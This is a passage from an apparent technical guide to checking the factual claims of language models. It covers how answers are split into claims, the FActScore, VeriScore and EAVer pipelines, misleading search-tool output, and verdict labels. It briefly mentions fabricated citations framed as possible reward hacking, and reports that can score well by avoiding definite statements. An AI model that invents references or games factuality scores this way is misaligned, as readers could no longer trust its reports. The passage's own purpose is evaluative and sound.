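A different model can expose some repeated errors, because models don't always share them. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error in Tan and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues found that when a model's own samples agreed, other models disagreed with it more often if it was wrong. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and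 stronger models may share more of their errors.

Agreement among samples should therefore never count as a "confirmed" verdict, since no one has consulted any evidence. Telling the model to argue against its answer doesn't seem to help either. *Unanimously Wrong* tested that instruction alone on 746 unanimous answers, and none changed. Adding retrieved documents containing evidence against the answer overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones.

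## How is an answer split into claims and matched to evidence?

A verifier that consults outside evidence rarely checks a long answer in one go, because a single search won't cover everything in it. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, found an average of 4.4 separate facts in each sentence of ChatGPT's biographies, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. Most systems therefore work through a pipeline:

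1. Select the sentences that evidence could settle, leaving out opinions, advice and fiction.
2. Split each sentence into claims.
3. Restore what a claim lost in the split, such as the name behind a pronoun or a date from an earlier sentence.
4. Search for evidence on each claim.
5. Judge each claim against what the search returned.
6. Combine the verdicts into a result for the sentence or the whole answer.

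A language model usually handles the first three steps and the fifth. Mistakes in the early steps are hard to correct because the later steps work only on the claims that the early ones produce.

### One sentence, split three ways

Suppose an answer contains the sentence "Marie Curie's daughter Irène was born in Paris in 1897 and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911." The birth details are right, but the prize year is wrong. Irène Joliot-Curie won that prize in 1935, and 1911 is the year her mother won it.

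| Split | Claim about the prize | What the search finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Irène Joliot-Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911 | She won it in 1935 | Contradicted |
| Pronoun left in | She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911 | Marie Curie won it in 1911 | Confirmed |
| Date dropped | Irène Joliot-Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry | She won it in 1935 | Confirmed |

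With both bad splits, the false date goes undetected. In the last row, the verifier gives the right verdict on the claim it received, so a better search or judge wouldn't help.

Real splitters make similar mistakes. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about Albert Einstein that yields the claim "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", which its system repairs by restoring the name. It also reports that splitting with FActScore's instructions dropped the number from "1,000 years" in a claim about climate, and turned what some people "said they thought" into a statement of what they believed. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) warns that a splitter can also replace a false birth date with the true one, so that the verifier confirms a date the answer never gave.

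*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) lists five properties of a good split. Each claim should be checkable, follow from the original sentence, make sense alone and have a level of detail that suits the verifier. Together, the claims should cover everything checkable in the sentence. A claim that keeps the pronoun doesn't make sense alone. Dropping the date leaves out something checkable, and changing it produces a claim that doesn't follow from the sentence.

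Their splitter handles each sentence in four steps within a single request. It decides whether the sentence contains anything checkable, rewrites it to stand alone using only the user's question and up to two sentences on either side, notes relationships that the split must preserve (such as cause, time order or who said something), and extracts the claims. If the surrounding text doesn't show who "she" is, the model is instructed to report that it can't restore the context. That seems safer than guessing, since a wrong name can produce a confident verdict about the wrong person.

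### From FActScore to VeriScore

Min and colleagues built FActScore to measure how factual a model's writing is. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. A model listed the facts in each biography, human annotators corrected the list, and other annotators checked each fact against English Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5%. Perplexity's citations were little help in spotting errors, since they accompanied 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

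Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated it. Their program retrieved Wikipedia passages and asked a model whether each fact was true. When ChatGPT judged the facts without any passages, it estimated InstructGPT's score at 82.1%, almost double the score from human checking. With the passages, its estimate was 47.6%. Most of its remaining errors came from accepting unsupported facts.

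The score assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions are reasonable for biographies and Wikipedia, but less so for a contested medical question.

FActScore left pronouns in claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game". SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, added a step to rewrite vague claims and another to remove irrelevant ones. It also searched Google instead of Wikipedia, so it could check claims about more subjects.

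*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024; not the Song who tested fresh sessions) found that SAFE still extracted almost everything, including "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". SAFE's relevance check also discarded some claims worth checking. VeriScore extracts only claims about a specific event or state. It goes through the answer one sentence at a time, showing the model up to three sentences before and one after. The model can then fill in names and dates as it extracts the claims, so no separate rewriting step is needed.

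Human raters preferred VeriScore's claim lists to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. The setup favored VeriScore, because raters were told to prefer the list with the least uncheckable material, and the researchers had left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money.

Annotators then judged 320 of VeriScore's claims against up to ten Google results each. They found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted, and the other 42% inconclusive. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims under one negative label. The search results contradicted only nine of the 144 claims with that label. A "not supported" flag from this kind of pipeline therefore usually means that the search didn't find enough evidence to settle the claim, not that the claim is false.

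Some claims are hard to split. VeriScore gives the example of a claim that a 1968 karate title "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A search may confirm both the title and the reputation without showing that the title strengthened the reputation.

### When does splitting help?

Magomere and colleagues compared several ways of splitting text, testing them on biographies and on longer answers from ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for supported text and one for unsupported text.

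| Splitting method | Average claims per text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's instructions | 22.9 | 65.5% |
| VeriScore's instructions | 8.3 | 69.8% |
| Magomere and colleagues' trained model | 8.1 | 71.8% |
| DyDecomp, which learns when to split | 1.7 | 65.9% |

DyDecomp ran with a different verifier, so its result isn't strictly comparable. Still, both extremes did worse than the middle.

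Splitting too finely adds trivial claims, such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date", each of which the verifier might wrongly flag. In the biography tests, a sentence passed only if all its claims passed, and FActScore's instructions produced about 11 claims per sentence. If a verifier wrongly flagged 5% of true claims, independently of one another, it would flag 43% of entirely true sentences with 11 claims (1 − 0.95¹¹), but only 10% of those with two.

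Splitting an answer into too few claims hides errors among true statements. DyDecomp recognized only 8% of the unsupported Copilot answers as unsupported. Magomere and colleagues suggest that searching with a whole passage is less likely to find evidence against one detail in it.

The evidence also has to match each part of a claim, as Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) found in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. They split 399 complex rumors from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims and had annotators mark the news passages relevant to each one. Qwen3-14B then judged whether each rumor was true or false.

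| What the model received with the rumor | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All the evidence, without any split | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, each followed by all the evidence | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, each followed by its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims with their own evidence but no verdicts | 0.549 |

Only the third arrangement significantly improved macro-F1 over the unsplit version. It is an ideal case, because a real pipeline has to find the matching evidence and work out the verdicts itself. When Qwen predicted the sub-claims' verdicts, it scored 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with all the evidence repeated, though on a smaller test set. On a second dataset, where the researchers could only repeat the evidence and had no verdicts to supply, splitting lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

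Leaving a sub-claim undecided may do less harm than guessing. A simpler model left 35% of sub-claims undecided, compared with 16% for Qwen, and was clearly worse at labeling them. Yet with matched evidence, its verdicts led to a final score of 0.584, nearly the same as Qwen's. This result only weakly supports Akhter and colleagues' advice to leave uncertain sub-claims undecided, because the simpler model's results varied widely between runs and it recognized only 4% of the false sub-claims.

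Tran and colleagues report a larger benefit on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, where splitting raised accuracy from 54.1% to 79.9%. On FEVER, where most claims are already simple, splitting raised accuracy only from 89.8% to 90.0%, and FActScore-style splitting lowered it to 80.9%. In their SciFact example, a claim lists three effects of a gene variant and only the third is wrong. When the model judges the claim as a whole, the evidence for the first two effects leads it to accept all three.

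The outcome in this example also depends on how the pipeline combines verdicts. In one place, Tran and colleagues describe a majority vote, which would pass the claim by two to one. In another, they describe a rule that rejects the whole claim if the evidence contradicts any part. The stricter rule makes more sense here, but it could inflate the result on SciFact, where 124 of the 188 claims are false. A program that rejected every claim would score 66%, well above the model's score without splitting. Only 12% of the claims join separate assertions with a conjunction, so splitting probably doesn't explain the whole gain of 26 points.

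### EAVer: one model for the whole pipeline

Pipelines that treat each claim separately often search for the same pages again and again. SAFE may need 13 calls to models and search engines for a single claim. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, instead trained one model to run every step in a shared context:

1. The model lists the answer's claims. It gives each one a central subject and a confidence level of high, medium or low.
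2. It groups the claims that have the same subject.
3. If its confidence is high for every claim in a group, it judges them without searching. Otherwise, it makes one search for the whole group.
4. After a search, it writes a one-sentence memo with the decisive names, dates and numbers. The memo stays in the context, so the model can use it for later claims.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and repeats all the verdicts in a final list.

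Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the training examples. It received the correct claims and verdicts in advance, but had to run real searches and justify each verdict without mentioning this answer key. Zheng and colleagues discarded any example with a faulty format, a wrong verdict or a reference to the key, which left 1,447 examples containing 19,334 verdicts. They trained open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on these examples.

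An optional second stage trains only the verdicts. The researchers collected cases in which the model had found enough evidence but misjudged a claim. They copied each transcript and corrected only the verdicts, which gave 794 pairs. About half the pairs corrected false acceptances and the rest corrected false alarms, so the model couldn't do well just by flagging more claims.

The training method, direct preference optimization, teaches a model to make one text in a pair more likely relative to the other. It normally counts every token, but here the score of a transcript y counts only the verdict tokens:

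s(y) = Σ mₜ log p(yₜ | all earlier text)

The mask mₜ is 1 for a token that expresses a verdict and 0 for any other token. If Δs is how much a transcript's score has risen since the start of this stage, the quantity to minimize is:

Loss = −log σ(β × [Δs(corrected) − Δs(original)])

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the corrected verdicts become more likely relative to the wrong ones. Since both transcripts contain the same claims, searches and memos, this stage doesn't directly reward a different way of searching. For Qwen2.5-7B, the stage cut the false acceptance rate from 38.5% to 34.2% and raised macro-F1 from 71.8% to 72.3%.

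Zheng and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. They tested Qwen3-8B without the second stage, on a benchmark with human labels.

| Version | Searches per answer | False acceptance rate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.1 | 35.9% | 74.1% |
| Without grouping | 6.4 | 39.4% | 71.8% |
| Without the confidence check | 7.7 | 36.1% | 72.2% |
| Without reusing memos | 5.7 | 40.3% | 72.4% |

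The confidence check nearly halved the number of searches without letting more errors through. Grouping and memos reduced false acceptances, perhaps because the model could check related claims against the same evidence.

Confidence was still an unreliable guide to accuracy. On a different benchmark, 85.1% of verdicts were right when confidence was high, 67.3% when it was medium and 80.4% when it was low. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims seem familiar and lead to vague searches. For example, pages about Einstein's Nobel Prize mention both 1921, the year of the prize, and 1922, when he received it. High-confidence verdicts were also wrong about 15% of the time, and the model searches for high-confidence claims only if a less certain claim is in the same group.

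### Does search make a verifier more skeptical?

Zheng and colleagues compared EAVer with models that had no search and with earlier pipelines, including FIRE, which keeps searching until it can reach a verdict on a claim. They used two benchmarks. One came from *VeriFastScore* (2025), which trained a faster version of VeriScore, and the other was FaStFact-Bench, which has human labels.

| Verifier | Searches per answer | False acceptance, VeriFastScore | False acceptance, FaStFact-Bench |
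|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 89.2% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 74.2% | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 68.8% | 42.1% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 64.0% | 65.6% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 64.0% | 48.1% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 56.6% | 47.4% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 55.5% | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 38.3% | 36.3% |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 41.6% | 35.9% |

Without search, even Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 68.8% of the unsupported claims on one benchmark and 42.1% on the other. A model can't verify a plausible detail about an obscure subject from memory, and these models tended to accept such details.

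Search didn't reliably fix this. Four of the five earlier pipelines passed more bad claims on FaStFact-Bench than Claude did without searching. The prompted pipelines ran on GPT-4.1, which accepted 61.5% of the benchmark's bad claims by itself and 65.6% as part of SAFE, which ran more than 100 searches per answer. The verifier also has to avoid marking a claim as supported when the evidence is missing or partial, and access to a search engine doesn't make it do that.

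EAVer's training cut Qwen3-8B's false acceptance rate on FaStFact-Bench from 89.7% to 35.9%, with about 80% fewer searches than VeriFastScore. But the trained model still accepted more than a third of the bad claims, and the result depends on the underlying model. EAVer based on Llama-3.1-8B made 3.8 searches per answer and accepted 58.5% of the bad claims.

These rates are rough because they cover only the claims that a program could match to the answer key by wording, and FActScore's claims matched the FaStFact-Bench key poorly. The labels on the VeriFastScore benchmark are also uncertain, because they are VeriScore's automatic verdicts. When Zheng and colleagues ran VeriScore again with GPT-4.1, it accepted 55.5% of the claims labeled unsupported. This suggests that the labels depend heavily on which model judges the claims and what the search returns. The human labels on FaStFact-Bench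 are probably more reliable.

### When the evidence itself misleads

Many search results are irrelevant to the claim. In Song and colleagues' annotation, the first Google result supported or contradicted the claim 35.6% of the time, and the tenth 13.3%. For example, one claim was that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. The results didn't mention stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together, so the verifier couldn't decide.

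A pipeline can filter search results before judging a claim. In *Fact in Fragments* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a program retrieves passages with a similar meaning to the claim, then a second model reorders them by how much they help to verify it. The system also extracts one claim at a time, using earlier verdicts to choose the next. That may keep the claims coherent, but a wrong early verdict could also affect which claims are chosen later.

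Several sources may agree because they copied one another. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article that said a film had brought its director several awards for a debut, although a table in the same article listed only one. Any website that repeated the sentence would look like further confirmation. Repeated searches can also make a claim look better supported than it is, since 23.5% to 66.5% of the links returned for an answer in the earlier pipelines were duplicates. A verifier should trace a claim to its original source where it can, and count copies only once.

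A search tool's output can also hide what the tool did. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive of 17,807 documents. When the assistant searched for documents from 1920, the tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)". There were 4,772 matching documents, but the tool never fetched more than 20. An assistant that reported a total of 20 would be wrong, and a verifier that compared its answer with the tool's output would miss the error.

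Jeffries tested four such defects by showing models the same tool results with the original or similarly incomplete wording, and then with complete wording. Three models answered questions from these results, and three verifiers separately judged false answers that Jeffries had written.

| What the incomplete wording hid | Answers with unsupported claims: incomplete wording | Complete wording | False answers accepted: incomplete wording | Complete wording |
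|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search covered only part of a document | 100% | 8% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| More results existed | 62% | 0% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| A page number was only an estimate | 100% | 20% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| An ID belonged to a document, not a scanned page | 100% | 94% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

For the first three defects, the verifiers went from accepting all 90 false answers to rejecting all 90. Clearer wording hardly helped with the IDs. Models still presented a number as a scan ID even when the output labeled it a document ID. Jeffries recommends having the software reject the wrong kind of ID.

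The question put to the verifier also affects its verdict. Jeffries tested verifiers on 46 false answers that models had written about incomplete searches and result lists. Verifiers accepted 96% when asked whether the tool's output supported the answer, and 98% when asked whether the answer was correct. With the missing facts added, they accepted 61% as supported and none as correct. A verifier that checks only for support can overlook a fact showing that the answer is wrong.

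Jeffries chose cases that were known to cause trouble, so these rates don't show how often tools mislead verifiers in general. The complete wording also included instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent, and adding the missing facts without those instructions might have less effect. But an audit of two popular open-source agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, found similar defects in both, so the problem isn't confined to one archive.

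A verifier can check claims about code by running tests instead of searching for documents. For example, it can call a function with empty input to see whether the function handles it. Test results are often stronger evidence than a web page, but they cover only the cases tested. A test report can also mislead in the same way as the archive's search tool, for example by printing "all tests passed" without listing skipped tests.

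## What separates confirmed, contradicted and unsupported claims?

Once a pipeline has found a passage about a claim, the verifier has to decide how the two are related. Researchers studied this problem long before chatbots, under the name textual entailment. A system reads a passage and a statement, then decides whether the passage implies the statement (usually labeled "entailment"), conflicts with it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral").

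*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a fact-checking task by making the system find the passage itself. Annotators wrote claims based on Wikipedia sentences and altered many, for example by negating them or swapping a name. Other annotators, who didn't know which sentence a claim came from, labeled the 185,445 claims Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. They also recorded the sentences that justified each Supported or Refuted label.

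Requiring those sentences makes the task much harder. The researchers' own program labeled 50.9% of claims correctly, but only 31.9% when it also had to return the right evidence, so over a third of its correct labels lacked adequate evidence.

Later papers use other names for similar verdicts, and sometimes a name's meaning changes from one paper to another. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles from memory and labeled the claims supported, refuted or insufficient, but reported the totals as true, false and unverifiable. In *LongSearchEval*, Liu, Li and Tan (2026) used "unverifiable" only for answers whose cited pages wouldn't open. *TRUE* (2022), which compared methods for checking consistency, merged FEVER's Refuted and NotEnoughInfo claims under one label.

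| Scheme | Confirmed | Contradicted | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
| Thorne and colleagues | Supported | Refuted | NotEnoughInfo |
| Saeed and Razniewski | Supported, or true | Refuted, or false | Insufficient, or unverifiable |
| *TRUE* | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Liu, Li and Tan | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |

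### A rule for each verdict

These rules combine FEVER's instructions to its annotators with the instructions that Saeed and Razniewski gave their verifier.

| Verdict | What the verifier should quote | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Passages that together cover every part of the claim | Would someone who had only these passages have strong reason to believe the claim? |
| Contradicted | A passage that conflicts with a specific part of the claim | Is it impossible for the passage and the claim both to be true? |
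| Unsupported | The closest passage, if there is one, and a list of the places searched | Did the search include the places most likely to have the answer? |

A confirmed claim may need more than one quotation. One FEVER claim places the Rodney King riots in the most populous county in the United States. A page about the riots places them in Los Angeles County, but a second page is needed to show that this county is the most populous. About 17% of FEVER's claims needed several sentences of evidence.

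Evidence that seems to conflict with a claim does not always contradict it. Thorne and colleagues discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian" and a sentence that describes her as a Colombian singer. A person can hold both citizenships, so the researchers told annotators to choose NotEnoughInfo unless they found something more explicit, such as a report that Canada had refused her citizenship.

The same reasoning applies to the false claim that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910. A page that only gives 1911 as the year doesn't strictly rule out 1910, because a few people have won the chemistry prize twice. A page that also describes the 1911 prize as her second Nobel Prize, after physics in 1903, would rule it out.

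Thorne and colleagues told annotators to ignore their own knowledge, but nobody can do that completely. Their paper gives "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" as evidence against the claim that Kauai is Fiji's largest island, but the sentence contradicts the claim only if the reader knows that Hawaii isn't part of Fiji. A verifier can reasonably use such common knowledge if it states the assumption, so that someone else can reject it.

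The most common mistake is treating a claim as refuted when the source doesn't address it. Saeed and Razniewski's prompt includes the rule "Absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence" and three worked examples. If a claim says a school was founded in 1920, a source that gives 1850 refutes it, but a source that only mentions the school's location and art programs is insufficient. The researchers also wrote a program that looked for phrases such as "does not mention" in the explanations for refuted verdicts, and it changed 2.3% of those verdicts to insufficient.

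It is harder to say how long a verifier should search before giving up. FEVER's NotEnoughInfo label is meant for claims that nothing in Wikipedia could settle, but the researchers advised annotators to spend no more than two to three minutes on each claim. When experts searched all of Wikipedia for a sample of the claims, with no suggested time limit, they found that the ordinary annotators had recorded 72% of the evidence sentences. This doesn't mean that 28% of the verdicts were wrong, because many of the missing sentences were redundant, such as 34 film listings showing that Akshay Kumar is an actor. Some technical claims need far longer than three minutes. *DeepFact* (2026), which concerns long research reports written by AI, puts the time needed to verify a single claim at up to several hours.

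A workable rule sets the search limit in advance. The verifier could check the cited source, then the official or original source most likely to contain the fact, and then run one search that doesn't include the claimed answer. If none of these settles the claim, the verdict is unsupported. The verifier should also list what it checked, because "unsupported after a search of the company's annual reports" is much more informative than "unsupported".

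### Cases that don't fit neatly

The pipeline should normally send a partly true sentence back to be split into separate claims. It can then give the whole sentence the worst verdict among those claims, counting contradicted as worse than unsupported. A causal claim, like VeriScore's example about Chuck Norris's karate title, stays unsupported until a source supports the causal link itself.

Old sources cause trouble mainly when the claim is in the present tense. A 2015 page that describes the United Kingdom as a member of the European Union doesn't contradict the claim that it is now outside the EU, because both were true when written, but the page can't confirm the claim either. It would be good evidence for a claim about 2015, so the splitter should attach a date to any claim about the current state of something. Other conditions matter in the same way. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark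 for AI research reports, tells its verifier that a difference in operating conditions doesn't establish a contradiction.

When reliable sources disagree, as they do about whether the Nile or the Amazon is longer, none of the three verdicts fits well because there is evidence on both sides. If one source is clearly closer to the facts, such as a court record compared with a blog post about the case, the verifier can follow it and explain why. Otherwise, it seems safest to quote both sources and mark the claim as disputed.

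The verifier needs a tolerance for rounded numbers before it sees the evidence. "About 400 people" fairly describes 396, and most readers would probably accept 385, but not 310. Words such as "many" and "significant" often have no testable meaning. Thorne and colleagues excluded 6.6% of their generated claims as too vague or ambiguous, including "Sons of Anarchy premiered", which has no date or place. Excluding vague claims has a drawback, though. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, warns that a report can get a high factuality score by avoiding definite statements.

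Opinions shouldn't receive a verdict. No source can confirm that a film is the best ever made, although one could confirm that it came first in a critics' poll. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) studied 800 claims taken from reviewers' comments on scientific papers, 356 of which a model classified as subjective. Removing the subjective claims would not have eliminated most disagreements about verdicts. When two models labeled the claims, a human had to settle their disagreements slightly more often for factual claims (41.4%) than for subjective ones (38.2%).

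Unlike claims that something exists, claims that something doesn't exist are easier to contradict than to confirm. Finding one seller contradicts "no company sells this drug", but even a hundred failed searches don't confirm it. Confirming it requires either a source that states the absence directly or a complete list, such as a regulator's register of every approved product.

The same problem arises when a verifier suspects that a model has invented a reference. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) labels references real, fabricated or unverifiable. It allows "fabricated" only with positive evidence that the work doesn't exist or that the citation leads to a different one, so a failed search isn't enough. This caution is sensible because some of Song's reviewers flagged real but unfamiliar software features as nonexistent.

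### Does the source support it, and is it true?

A cited claim raises three questions: whether the cited source supports it, whether any reliable source supports it, and whether it is true. The answers often differ. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems that write financial research reports, found that 10% to 20% of claims couldn't be verified from their citations.

One report gave February 2024 as the end date of a British investigation into Amazon and cited the regulator's page about the case. That page gives the date as 3 November, so it contradicts the claim even though the citation is real and relevant.

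Another report put the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion. Other sources support this figure, so the claim is confirmed even though its citation is useless. The researchers couldn't find the cited page, even in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and concluded that it had never existed. The archive doesn't save every page, so the failed search is strong grounds for suspicion but not proof.

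A citation can also support a false claim, as when a report accurately repeats a mistake from the page it cites.

*CompareDR* handles this by asking its verifier for two verdicts on each claim. The verifier can use only the source the report cited for the citation verdict, but all the available evidence for the fact verdict. For the Synopsys claim, the citation verdict would be "insufficient material" and the fact verdict "supported". Even the fact verdict doesn't directly establish whether the claim is true, because any verifier can only assess what the evidence it consulted supports. Readers have to judge how far to trust that evidence.

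Wu (2026), in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, introduced ClaimProbe, an audit that splits a system's research report into claims and compares them with the evidence the system retrieved. It measures hallucination separately from misattribution, which is citing a source that doesn't support the claim. It also measures the share of necessary facts that the report includes. Wu found that strong systems misattributed claims and left out key evidence even when their scores on a general grading rubric stayed stable.

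Wu then replaced only the report-writing component of three existing systems. The new writer first extracts facts from the sources, arranges them in an outline, and drafts each section from claims that remain linked to their sources. Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, and the reports included 1.2 to 1.7 times as many of the necessary facts. This suggests that many errors arise during writing, after the system has found the right evidence. But ClaimProbe checks claims against the retrieved evidence, so it can't show whether that evidence was correct.

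Numbers are especially easy to misattribute, since a figure can be real but belong to a different experiment. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested a program that checks where the numbers in AI-written papers come from. Human annotators could trace 75% of the 211 numbers they examined. Before the program compared the context of each number, 77% of the numbers it approved were traceable, barely better than the 75% it would have reached by approving everything. Comparing contexts raised this to 92%, but the program then approved only 60% of the traceable numbers. A verifier therefore needs to quote enough text to show what a number measures.

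The journalist Karina Petrova (2026) reports in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* that an analysis found one in nine claims in those summaries lacked support in the cited sources. This figure measures only whether the cited sources supported the claims, not how many claims were false.

### What a single negative label hides

Suppose a verifier checks 100 claims and finds 80 confirmed, 5 contradicted and 15 unsupported. A two-way scheme would group the last 20 together as "not supported". But the 5 contradicted claims need correcting, and the verifier already has the passage that shows what is wrong, while the other 15 need a further search, more cautious wording or removal. A text with 15 contradicted claims and 5 unsupported ones would get the same total, so a reader who sees only that number can't tell whether a text has many errors or is just poorly sourced.

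Merging the "contradicted" and "unsupported" labels is reasonable for some purposes. A company that publishes only claims it can document will hold back all 20 claims, whether they are contradicted or unsupported. Merging also avoids the difficult decision of whether a source contradicts a claim or just doesn't address it. But the merged label doesn't show how much of the text is wrong, which is what most readers care about.

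Saeed and Razniewski's results show how large the difference can be. Starting from an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush, GPT-5 mini wrote roughly a million articles without access to sources, following the links in each article to choose new subjects. The researchers randomly sampled 1,000 articles, extracted up to ten claims from each, and had a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, compare the claims with Wikipedia or selected websites. In the table, a subject's distance is the number of links between it and the starting article. The rows for particular distances come from additional samples.

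| Subjects | Articles checked | True | False | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, in Wikipedia | 567 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Two links away, in Wikipedia | 184 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| Six links away, in Wikipedia | 102 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample, not in Wikipedia | 311 | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

In the first row, the evidence contradicted only about one claim in 80. With two labels, that row would show "31.6% not supported", and many people would take that as the share of errors.

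Saeed and Razniewski go further and argue that the model doesn't make more false statements about obscure subjects, and that the evidence doesn't cover the model's knowledge. Their data can't establish this. An invented detail about an obscure person is unlikely to conflict with anything in a short Wikipedia article, so it would count as unverifiable. One would also expect a model to guess most about obscure subjects. In a smaller test with the same writing settings, only 6.0% of claims were unverifiable, but 4.5% were false. The subjects differed, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with missing evidence hiding false claims.

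The search was also narrow. For subjects in Wikipedia, the verifier had access only to the subject's own article, even if another article contained the fact. Some of the 30.5% might be easy to confirm with one more search.

The false share is so low that a few verifier errors could change it substantially too. A human annotator reviewed 33 verdicts of each kind from the Wikipedia test and agreed with 31 of the insufficient verdicts, 29 of the supported and 27 of the refuted. If one in 33 insufficient verdicts should have been "refuted", the false share would rise from 1.2% to about 2.1%. The published totals for this check are inconsistent, because they list only 24 claims that the annotator judged refuted, even though the annotator agreed with 27 refuted verdicts. Unverifiable claims probably do greatly outnumber contradicted ones, as VeriScore's annotators also found with Google results,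 but the exact false share is unreliable.

### When is another label worth adding?

Many schemes divide the unsupported group further. The Fake News Challenge of 2017, which Thorne and colleagues describe, separated articles that report a claim neutrally from articles that are irrelevant to it. That distinction can help someone fix a pipeline, because many irrelevant articles suggest that the search is bad. It matters less to someone who only wants to know whether to believe the claim.

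The label "source unavailable" is more widely useful. The right response is to try the page again or find another copy, and a program can usually detect the problem without judging meaning. Liu, Li and Tan apply the label only if every cited page fails for a reason such as a timeout or a block against automated visitors. They count missing, invented and irrelevant citations as incorrect, so a system can't improve its score by citing pages that don't exist. They also report two scores, one that gives no credit to answers whose sources are unavailable and one that counts those answers as correct. The difference between the scores shows how much access problems could affect the results.

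"Partially supported" is more troublesome because it doesn't identify which part of a claim is wrong, and verifiers can use it to avoid a definite verdict. *RefVerifier* (2026) checks whether the papers cited in a scientific manuscript support its statements. Its verifier chose "Partially Supported" for 25 of 118 claims where the human annotator had chosen "Supported". Real sentences are often partly right, but it is usually better to split them into smaller claims and keep the partial label as a last resort for claims that can't be split.

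More labels don't necessarily lead to more disagreement between people. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues used four labels: supported, partially supported, not supported and not determined. Two trained annotators who labeled 300 claims had an agreement score (kappa) of about 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among FEVER's annotators was 0.68 with three labels, but they also had to find their own evidence.

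The choice of evidence made a much larger difference in *Peerify*. *Peerify* labeled 800 claims twice, once using the discussion between authors and reviewers and once using the scientific paper itself.

| Evidence used | Supported | Partially supported | Not supported | Not determined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 217 | 310 | 189 | 84 |
| Scientific paper | 207 | 93 | 141 | 359 |

The two sets have the same label for only 175 claims (22%), although their supported totals look similar. Random matching of the totals would produce about 20%. An author may concede a point that the paper never addresses, or dispute one that the paper seems to support. A verdict is therefore hard to interpret without a record of the evidence behind it, however many labels the scheme has.

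An extra label seems worthwhile if it leads to a different next step and people can apply it consistently. Other details can go in a separate field. For example, Saeed and Razniewski keep three verdicts but have the verifier add an error type, such as a wrong date, quantity or person, to each refuted claim. If the verifier confuses two error types, the verdict doesn't change.

### An instruction for the verifier

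This short instruction puts the rules into practice:

A model instance verifying a claim should use only the sources provided as evidence, not its memory. A claim is confirmed if the sources support every part of it, contradicted if a passage cannot be true together with it, and unsupported otherwise. A source that does not mention something does not contradict it. If reliable sources disagree, the verifier should mark the claim "unsupported", quote both sources and add the note "disputed". For other claims, it should copy the decisive passage exactly and name its source, or, if the claim is unsupported, copy the closest passage or write "none". It should also explain each verdict in one sentence that includes any assumption it made, and report any source that would not open.

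For the claim that Shakira is Canadian, a good result would look like this:

| Verdict | Quotation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | "Shakira is a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer" | She could hold Canadian citizenship as well, and the source does not rule this out. |

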